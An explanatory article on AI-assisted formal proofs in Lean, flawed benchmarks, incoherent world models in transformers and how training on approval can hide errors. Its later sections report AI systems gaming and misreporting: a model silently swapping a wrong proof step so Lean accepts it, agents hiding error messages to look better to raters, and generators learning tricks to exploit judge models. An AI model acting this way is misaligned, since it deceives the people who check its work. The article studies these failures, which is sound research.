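| Problem in ordinary language | The problem is false, ambiguous or misprinted |
| Formal statement | The translation drops a condition, omits part of the question or uses the wrong kind of number |
| Proof | The prover relies on an extra axiom, perhaps the very statement it should prove |
| Verdict | The kernel has a bug, or other software reports success without running it |
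| Reported result | A score or headline covers more than the formal statement does |

### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the "disproof", produced with AI assistance, on 25 July. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), reports that it exploited a bug in the kernel.

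When the kernel processed certain definitions, it built an internal version that left out some unused arguments, so it never checked those arguments. An invalid one could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", a statement from which any other follows. Lean's normal interface catches such arguments, so the disproof had to send its definition directly to the kernel, and an ordinary user was unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix an hour later.

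Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, a separately written checker. Nanoda did check the arguments that Lean's kernel skipped, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug. Those arguments contained an expression that the old version wrongly accepted, so the disproof passed both checkers. A fix for nanoda's bug existed before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

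Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worth the effort. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura argues that they still help, because a false proof must now exploit a different bug in each program. This case favours de Moura, since an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof. The August release notes for Lean (2026) list another kernel bug that could affect the recommended checking procedure unless users also ran an external checker. But a second checker must be up to date and independently written. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean because its code for these definitions was a port of Lean's.

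*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean. Claude models wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision and proved it consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself. It checks Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds. A bug in the compiler or other supporting software could still cause a wrong verdict, so another of the kernels runs the same algorithm in a different programming language.

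False proofs can also bypass the kernel. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a search command could make the program report success on a theorem that the kernel had never checked. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another false proof, which exploited compiled code. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Here the list included an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, so anyone who ran the command would have had reason to be suspicious.

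### Theorems that mean something else

Checking a proof with more kernels cannot correct a badly chosen statement. For example, a Lean kernel correctly accepts a proof that, for every natural number n, if n is below zero, then 1 = 2. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the theorem never applies. Mathematicians call such a statement vacuous, and it might look like a discovery if its conclusion were "this problem has a solution" instead of "1 = 2".

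The contradiction is usually harder to see. One problem in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, concerns an infinite word that repeats every N letters and has no shorter period. An early Lean version required that no number below N, including 0, be a period. But every word matches itself when shifted by zero letters, so no word could meet the condition, and a prover could derive the conclusion without any combinatorics. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

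Subtraction can also change a statement's meaning. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, because negative results aren't allowed and the designers chose to return 0 instead. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this flaw in FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems. One problem defines M as the set of all numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. It asks for a proof that N contains every element of M and at least one more.

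| b | b² − 4b + 5, ordinary arithmetic | b² − 4b + 5, Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

M contains 2, 5, 10 and so on. In ordinary arithmetic, N contains all of these and also 1, so the claim is true. In Lean's version, N starts at 5 and lacks 2, so the claim is false and no valid proof exists.

The same rule can make a hard problem trivial. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading Lean version. In effect, it requires primes p and q with p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. With p and q both 3, the left side is 6 − n, which Lean evaluates as 0 for every n from 6 upwards, even though 3 + 3 equals n only when n is 6. Six kernel checks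 correctly accepted the proof, because the Lean statement is true, but that statement is not Goldbach's conjecture.

### Defects in the benchmarks

To find out how common such defects are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five widely used Lean benchmarks, containing 10,318 problems counting repeats. The checks produced 4,833 findings, and the table lists the main types.

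| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 |
| Subtraction that may stop at zero | 796 |
| Function possibly used outside its domain, such as the square root of a negative number | 540 |
| Whole-number division | 538 |
| Statement entered as an axiom | 199 |
| Counterexample to the statement | 79 |

Most findings are only warnings. For example, the software flags a division if it can't confirm that the divisor is never zero, although the problem may guarantee this in a way the software doesn't recognise. Only 398 findings come with a mechanical certificate that something is wrong.

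Half of those seem to have a single cause. ProverBench, one of the five benchmarks, entered 199 statements as axioms, so a prover could "prove" each one by citing it. The other certified defects amount to about 2% of the problems. This isn't a true defect rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions and the software can't detect a statement that makes sense but differs from the original. For example, one olympiad problem was to prove an inequality and find when the two sides are equal. Several Lean versions include only the inequality.

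The researchers also tested judge models on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its flags were correct. A judge like this can help direct a human reviewer's attention but can't replace the reviewer.

Human reviewers make mistakes too, and the audit seems to contain one. It describes a textbook exercise as failing in Lean because the translation omits the condition that the vector space is finite-dimensional. The exercise asks for a subspace that shares only the zero vector with a given subspace and, together with it, spans the whole space. Such a subspace also exists in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean provides, so the translated theorem differs from the textbook's but is still true.

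Defective statements can lower or raise a prover's score. The researchers corrected 20 problems with certified defects that made them unprovable. Two provers that had solved none of the defective versions solved three and two of the corrected ones, respectively. In ProofNet, another of the benchmarks, many statements were weaker than the original problems, and repairing them lowered the provers' pass rates. The two effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score doesn't indicate that a benchmark is sound.

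### What Lean checked in the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can blow up in finite time, meaning that a smooth flow can stop being smooth. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI had also fully formulated its results in Lean. Hales's list of formalized results includes the theorem for fluids subject to an external force.

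OpenAI also published a written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that readers can't assume Lean checked that argument too.

In a toy example, GPT-6 Astra received a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the original argument is still wrong. An AI system that keeps revising until Lean accepts its work has a strong incentive to replace a faulty step instead of translating it.

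The OpenAI example is less dramatic. Lemma 8.6 concerns a function F on a square whose opposite edges join, so that F repeats in both directions. F is the rate of change of a second function, φ, in one fixed direction. The lemma limits how large φ and its derivatives up to order m can be. The written version requires limits on F and its derivatives up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean theorem requires them up to order m + 5. The written claim is stronger because it assumes less about F.

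The extra derivative comes from the way each proof adds up a series. F is a sum of waves, and the calculation for a wave of frequency k goes roughly as follows:

- Limits on m + 4 derivatives of F mean that the wave's size is at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴.
- Solving for φ can multiply this by k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by kᵐ, which leaves 1/k³.
- About k waves have a frequency near k, so together they contribute about 1/k². The sum of 1/k² over all k is finite, which gives the limit on φ.

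The Lean proof uses one more derivative, so each wave contributes about 1/k⁴ and the sum is again finite. The written calculation looks correct, so the lemma is probably true as printed, but Lean has checked only the weaker version.

A second mismatch, in an estimate involving pressure, is harder to assess. The Lean bound includes a quantity that doesn't appear in the written one, and its proof is different. But the Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment, whereas the written bound allows exceptions on a set of times with total length zero.

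| Question | What would settle it | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Is the theorem true as stated in Lean? | The Lean proof | Yes, it is proved |
| Is the written argument correct? | Refereeing | Bastounis and colleagues make no claim |
| Does the Lean proof follow the written argument? | Comparing them step by step | Not in the two places described |

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. They object to treating it as a substitute for refereeing the written proof, which needs the same scrutiny as any other. If the Lean proof closely follows the written one elsewhere, it is still good evidence for those parts, but we can't tell from two examples how much of the argument that covers.

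The researchers also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every mathematical text, whether its definitions refer to anything and so whether a faithful translation exists. Lean can hide a definition that refers to nothing, because it assigns 0 as the least element of an empty set of natural numbers. But a careful reader can still check a particular lemma, as the researchers did.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has replied, but specialists have begun working on the problem. Coquand (2026), in *Unit*, presents a proof checker that reports which definitions it had to expand at each step. A reader can compare this report with the written proof. If the written proof doesn't explain an expansion, the checked proof may rest on a different argument. Coquand cautions that the arguments may differ even when the report matches the written proof.

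In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. The post argues that AI-written Lean code is real evidence only after certain tests, which nobody had yet run systematically on this release.

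### Translating whole papers

An AI system that translates a whole paper has many opportunities to change a statement. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined one of the books. Meta had counted 56% of the book's target statements as formalized, but the user couldn't find one of these without a fatal error. Other AI models had done most of the checking for faithfulness.

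Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *Paper2Lean*. Their system translated 20 research papers on mathematical optimization, and Lean accepted all 20 projects. Four experts then compared the Lean statements with the papers, with two experts reading each paper, and judged 473 of the 494 items (95.7%) faithful. The 21 unfaithful items came from seven of the 20 papers.

One of these papers proves that the speed of a certain system never increases and falls to zero faster than 1/t, where t is time. The Lean version assumes that the velocity tends to zero, along with several other facts that the paper derives. These facts follow from the paper's assumptions, so the Lean theorem is true. But anyone who wants to use it must first prove them, which was much of the work in the original proof.

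In another case, the assumption and the conclusion were the same property, so the proof was just `id`, which returns its input. The paper's claim that a particular trajectory converges was missing, but the system's semantic check had still passed the item.

If repeated attempts at a proof fail and the planning agent identifies a missing assumption, Paper2Lean can add it to the theorem. This is sometimes correct. In one source paper, the proof uses a condition "by hypothesis" that the theorem never lists, and the reviewers accepted the Lean version that added it. But Lean can't distinguish a forgotten assumption from one that merely makes the proof easier.

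*PaperFormalizer* (2026) gives such decisions to the paper's author. AI agents first look for errors and ambiguities in the paper and propose repairs in ordinary mathematical language. The author must approve any repair that would substantially change a main result. After the agents write the Lean version, a web page lists each hypothesis of a Lean theorem beside the assumption it represents and marks any that the paper doesn't state. The author can then confirm the hypotheses one by one without reading the Lean proof. An extra assumption like the one about velocity should stand out there.

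The developers tried this on three of their own papers. In one, on treatment effects in extreme events, five of the seven results were wrong as printed. For one formula, the reviewing agent built an example in which the formula gives 3/2 but the correct value is 3/4. The authors accepted weaker versions of the results, which Lean then verified. During the run, the system recorded 94 places where it had to make the intended reading explicit. In another paper, all 12 results passed as printed.

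Three papers by the tool's own developers are little evidence of how well other authors would do. A tired author could approve a long list of hypotheses without reading it properly, as code reviewers do with code. The method also depends on somebody knowing what each statement should mean. If an AI system wrote the paper, a specialist would have to work that out from the text alone.

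## Can correct-looking answers come from an incoherent model of the world?

A proof checker examines one proof at a time, but some errors appear only when someone compares many outputs. A navigation model could give good directions for almost every trip and still treat the same street corner differently depending on how the driver got there. Researchers use the term "implicit world model" for the picture of the world that a model's answers imply. They have to infer this picture from the answers, whereas they can watch the predictions of a video model that a robot uses for planning.

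### Directions without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used records of New York taxi rides to create turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, such as "north, east, east". They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction without a map. They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random walks through the streets. On new trips, nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

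Legal turns are weaker evidence of a coherent world model than they seem. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. Each column holds 1,000 discs, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

The researchers therefore devised two stricter tests:

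- **Same place.** Two routes that lead to the same corner, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. If north then east leads to the same corner as east then north, the driver's options from there can't depend on which route they took.
- **Different places.** Routes that lead to different corners should allow different continuations. The difference may appear only several turns later. From one corner a driver might be able to go east, east and north, while from another the road turns south after the second block.

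A model "allows" a continuation if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. The researchers also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% |
| Same place: continuations match | 10% | 50% |
| Different places: real differences that the model reflects | 20% | 100% |
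| Different places: the model's differences that are real | 35% | 99% |
| Whole route is legal, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Whole route is legal, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Whole route is legal, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Whole route is legal, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's directions for 6,400 trips. They kept the real intersections and added streets only as the directions required. The resulting map included flyovers that don't exist and streets labelled north-west that ran east. When they drew a map from correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate, it was much closer to the real one. The model's mistakes were therefore more than random errors in directions based on a correct map.

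However, the impossible map and the failures on detours are less closely connected than they seem. The random-walk model produced that map, yet 97% of its routes were legal even when the researchers replaced half its turns. The shortest-route model did far worse, but its training data contained only the best routes, so detours were unfamiliar to it.

The tests are also strict in some ways. A model trained on shortest routes learns to give legal but wasteful turns a low probability, and the tests count any turn below 1% as forbidden. On the same-place test, a continuation with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other counts as a contradiction, and one contradiction fails the pair. Vafa and colleagues did try other thresholds.

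In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoid thresholds. They trained 24 small chess models and had each play an opponent that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. Every model made at least one illegal move. One model, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when its opponent played the moves to which the model assigned the highest probability. This rose to 67% against random moves and 97% against the opponent trying to provoke illegal replies.

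Balogh and Jelasity could often work out the positions of the pieces from a model's internal activity, but in most of the models this information had no causal role in choosing the next move. A similar analysis of the taxi models identified the driver's current intersection more than 90% of the time. That shows the models contained the information, but not that they used it to choose a turn.

### Orbits without gravity

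Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately as ellipses. Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

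They then trained the model further on examples of the force acting on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that already used this law internally should need few examples, but this model predicted the forces poorly. The researchers ran software that searches for a formula to fit the predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same software recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method that was given the true masses and positions.

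This is good evidence that the model hadn't learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse. It is weaker evidence that the model followed five laws of its own, because a formula search can fit strange expressions to predictions that are merely inaccurate.

A smaller test used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining values without being told that they were forces. In the published example, the value at (−26.06, −7.01) is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying it by the squared distance from the sun, about 728, gives 0.0212. This product should be the same everywhere because the masses don't change. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the force should be 0.0212/657, or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

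Most of the models' answers were poor, although anyone who recognised the numbers as forces could have done the rest with a calculator. The models had certainly encountered Newton's law in training. They may have learned it but failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the orbit model's failure to its design. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. They found that it had learned this only roughly, which would make it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force. They trained new transformers on numerical coordinates and varied how many past positions the models could use.

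| Past positions available | Ellipse dimensions readable from internal activity (R²) | Force readable from internal activity (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

With two positions, the model almost has to calculate the force to predict the next one. If r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions and Δt is the time between them, the next position is roughly 2r₂ − r₁ + aΔt², where the only unknown is a, the acceleration due to gravity. With 100 positions, the model can fit an ellipse and continue the curve instead.

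So transformers can represent Newtonian forces, but limiting them to two positions may not work for the original problem. Liu and colleagues gave every simulated sun the same mass. If the suns had different masses, as in the earlier study, two positions wouldn't be enough to determine how strongly a particular sun pulls. The model given 100 positions, which fits ellipses, also predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer who selected for accuracy alone would choose it.

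### Defining a concept and using it

Examiners similarly infer general understanding from a few answers. If a student defines a haiku correctly, a teacher can trust them to recognise one, because people tend to misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this inference fails for language models. They call the resulting illusion of understanding "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages a Russian minister is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

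In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled in a verse with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

The paper tests seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks when producing an example and 40% when editing one. They misclassified about 27% of examples. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that random guessing scores 1.

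The models also judged their own examples in a separate query. With the same doubling undone, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. This kind of incoherence varied widely, even among models from 2024 and early 2025.

The main weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but many students can recite a definition they can't apply. The researchers accept that a teacher might want to see a student use the quadratic formula before crediting them with understanding it. When they also required models to classify some examples correctly, performance on further examples improved only modestly. Some of the psychology labels are also debatable, because they rest on experts' judgments of whether Reddit posts show a particular bias.

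Knowing a definition may make it harder to spot a faulty version of it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. In some cases, the reasoning models filled in the missing part from their own knowledge, while in others they identified the problem but still accepted the definition.

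### Explaining causes

Fluent causal explanations raise the same doubt. In *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, Hoang and Hasan (2026) showed models photographs and asked questions such as what a strong wind would do to the umbrellas on a beach. The models answered directly in one condition, while in the other they first had to write a causal chain, such as "strong wind → force on umbrellas → umbrellas topple".

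Two judge models scored the plain answers and the chains from 0 to 10. If T is the average score for plain answers and C the average for chains, the abstraction gap is (T − C)/T. A gap of 0 means the chains scored as well as the answers, and a gap of 1 means the chains scored 0. Seven of the eight main models had an average gap of about 0.5 or more. For four of the eight, the table shows the scores on questions about how a scene would differ in other circumstances, and the gaps calculated from them.

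| Model | Plain answers | Chains | Gap | Responses in the requested format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.94 | 7.61 | 0.04 | 89.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.68 | 2.05 | 0.69 | 10.9% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 6.92 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 9.0% |
| CogVLM2 | 8.11 | 1.37 | 0.83 | 1.6% |

The last column suggests that some models may have failed to follow the instructions, which is a simpler explanation than missing causal understanding. CogVLM2 usually wrote ordinary text with no chain, and LLaVA-RLHF left 76.4% of its responses blank. Hoang and Hasan argue correctly that the fault lies in the models, because others coped with the same instructions, but the fault could be in following instructions rather than in understanding causes. Separating the steps with commas instead of arrows didn't help the weakest models, but asking for the answer before the chain cut Qwen-VL-Chat's gap from 0.50 to 0.14.

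The training experiment is also hard to interpret. MiniGPT-4's chain score fell from 2.05 to 0.54 after training on 45,000 examples, two-thirds of them with chains. After training on examples without chains, it scored 0.53. Hoang and Hasan conclude that such training can't create an ability that a model lacks. But a model trained on 30,000 chains should at least learn to write arrows, so the training may have gone wrong.

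GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference chains and was one of the two judges, although human ratings for two of the models showed the same pattern. A more basic problem is that a model could write a plausible chain and then answer without using it, so even a gap of zero wouldn't show that it reasoned causally. Among newer models, Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.31 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had none.

### Does incoherence matter?

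One reply is that people are inconsistent too. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) calls it odd to test models on problems that most people couldn't reason through without mistakes. This objection is fair for hard tests but weaker for a test about rhyming words. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that even in people, being able to do a task correlates imperfectly with being able to explain it or spot errors in it. On this view, a model that defines a concept but misapplies it has some of the abilities that make up understanding, so "illusion" is the wrong word. Evaluators should still test each ability separately, because one ability predicts the others even less reliably in models than in people.

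Another reply is that the taxi, orbit and chess models are tiny by current standards and learned only one kind of sequence. Vafa and colleagues also ran the taxi tests on GPT-4, using puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" gives the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so the model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but passed this kind of test only 21% of the time. Nobody seems to have published the same tests on the leading models of late 2026.

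The closest recent evidence is *EnigmaForge* (2026), which gives models stories that contain an unstated problem. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked second at reconstructing the facts, scoring 0.919 out of 1, but fourteenth at solving the problem, scoring 22.0 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.1 at solving the problem and did no better when told the question. Some current models therefore have a large gap between reconstructing the facts and using them, though at least one has almost no gap.

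Strict scoring may exaggerate the gap, because a model succeeds only if it gets every fact right and takes the right action. If a story had ten facts and a model got each one right 92% of the time, it would get all ten right in 43% of stories.

A third reply is that useful prediction may not need a coherent model. Kepler's ellipses predict orbits without any account of force, and the random-walk taxi model handled frequent detours despite its impossible map. However, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The two positions are compatible because the proof concerns general agents and the successes are on narrow tasks. A taxi firm that needs only the shortest route on open roads could use the first taxi model, but it would need a different one once the city closed a street.

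## Does training on approval make errors harder to see?

Developers also use evaluators' verdicts to shape what a model produces. They can generate many outputs and keep the one with the highest score, or train the model to produce more outputs like it. In preference training, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people rate outputs, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the generator learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Both selection and training increase whatever raises the score, whether or not it is related to correctness.

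### Selecting on a flawed score

Suppose an output's score is its quality plus its persuasiveness. The two vary independently and follow normal distributions, quality with a variance of 1 and persuasiveness with a variance of 3. If an output scores s above average, its expected quality above average is

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(persuasiveness)) = s/4

An output that scores 4 above average should therefore be about 1 above average in quality and 3 above average in persuasiveness.

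Selection still improves quality here, but the highest-scoring of 100 outputs would on average be 1.25 above the mean in quality, half of what a developer would get by choosing on quality directly.

But the bad outputs that remain are unusually persuasive. Among outputs that score 4, one that is 2 above average in quality is 2 above average in persuasiveness, while one that is 1 below average in quality must be 5 above average in persuasiveness. About one in eight outputs with this score is below average in quality, and those are the most persuasive of the group.

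Selection can even lower quality if persuasive outputs tend to be worse. With these variances, that happens when the correlation between persuasiveness and quality falls below about −0.58. A strict length limit might make the correlation more negative, because each sentence of reassurance would leave less room to show the working.

Training can go further than selection because it can make common the kinds of outputs that the original model would hardly ever have produced. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simple case in which every output is good or bad and a checker accepts or rejects it. The direction of learning depends only on the sign of the checker's discrimination, J: bad outputs gradually disappear if J is positive and take over if it is negative. The analysis keeps J fixed, but in practice J can fall during training if the remaining errors are subtler, as they were for the stronger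 generators that Zhou and colleagues tested.

### Raters who see only part of the work

A rater may have to judge an AI agent's work from a log or a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses preference training in this setting. Let G be the true value of what the agent did. The rater sees only the log, so they estimate G by averaging over what might have happened. Call this estimate G_obs. If each course of events always produces the same log, standard preference training with unlimited data favours the behaviour with the highest average G_obs, which may not have the highest average G.

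The rater overestimates the agent when G_obs is above G and underestimates it when G_obs is below G. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy (another way the agent could behave):

- Deceptive inflation means that the rater overestimates the agent by more on average, and the agent's apparent value is higher.
- Overjustification means that the rater underestimates the agent by less on average, but the true value of its work is lower.

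They prove that if training settles on a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best, that policy must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly best policy that looks worse to the rater. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and the rater would subtract a further r for a failure hidden this way. The log of a hidden failure is identical to the log of an agent that stopped after installing the drivers.

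Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, r is 5, and a rater who sees the short log thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 5 = −9, but the rater values it at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. An open failure is worth −4, and the rater values it correctly.

| Behaviour | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −1 |
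| Try CUDA with errors shown | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors hidden | 1 | 5 |

Training would favour hiding the errors. Hiding looks better than openness if the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here.

More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. If the rater's suspicion is 60% and only 30% of attempts succeed, the agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1, rather than make an open attempt, which is worth only 0.5. But the rater now values the short log at −5, so training favours the open attempt, because its log shows that the agent hid nothing.

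The weakest assumption is probably that the rater's suspicion never changes. A real rater who discovered one hidden failure would be more suspicious of the next short log. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the rater reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves, which they call unrealistic. They also tried a training method that accounts for what the rater can't see. It found the best behaviour in three of four toy cases where the standard method had failed, but it requires the developer to know what the rater believes.

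### A disputed experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong outputs more convincing to people. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

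The researchers trained the reading model on two reward models. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs, only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training score | False acceptance before | After | Rise, in percentage points |
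|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, scored by a model of people's verdicts on such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, scored by a model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, scored by two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Training on approval barely improved correctness. One wrong program passed all four tests that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain why they accepted more wrong programs. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, false acceptance rose much less.

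However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found what they consider major bugs in that study's code. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, about 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model didn't receive the passage. The generator usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check its answers against the passage, so training could reward almost nothing except how convincing an argument was.

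They corrected the version that used general chatbot preferences. With the full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, training raised accuracy to over 70%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original pattern depended on the older model or prompts as well as on the missing text.

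Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so they have no false acceptance rate to compare with the original 70.2%. They also didn't rerun the other two experiments. They point out that the programming software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

Wen and colleagues reply that they used flawed rewards by design. They argue that hurried raters can't check a long article either, and that nobody told the model to mislead people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They maintain that the deception was unintended, though they accept that others could define "unintended" differently. The replicators agree that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary preference training, and that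 the reported effect sizes are probably inflated.

The original study is still good evidence that training a model on a score that can't detect errors may make its errors harder for people to notice. It gives little reason to think that a typical commercial model has become 24 points more misleading, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer.

### Training against judge models

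Newer tests mostly use automated measures instead of timed human checks. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that preference training raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements). Such language could make errors harder to notice, but measuring how often it occurs doesn't show that people accept more wrong answers.

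Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied training against judge models more directly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller judges to imitate the ratings of a large reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained generators to score well with the smaller judges.

When the small judge gave its score immediately, the generator's training score kept rising while its score from the reference judge began to fall. When the small judge reasoned first, both scores rose, but the researchers read the outputs and found that the generator had learned a stock way of exploiting judges instead of doing what the user asked. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using this trick beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

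A developer who relied on a second, stronger judge to detect this problem would have missed it. Testing the small judges on fixed examples wouldn't have given much warning either, because after training, the two kinds agreed with the reference judge to a similar degree. Training hid these errors from judge models, but a person would probably have noticed at once that the outputs didn't do the task.

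### Trying again until the tests pass

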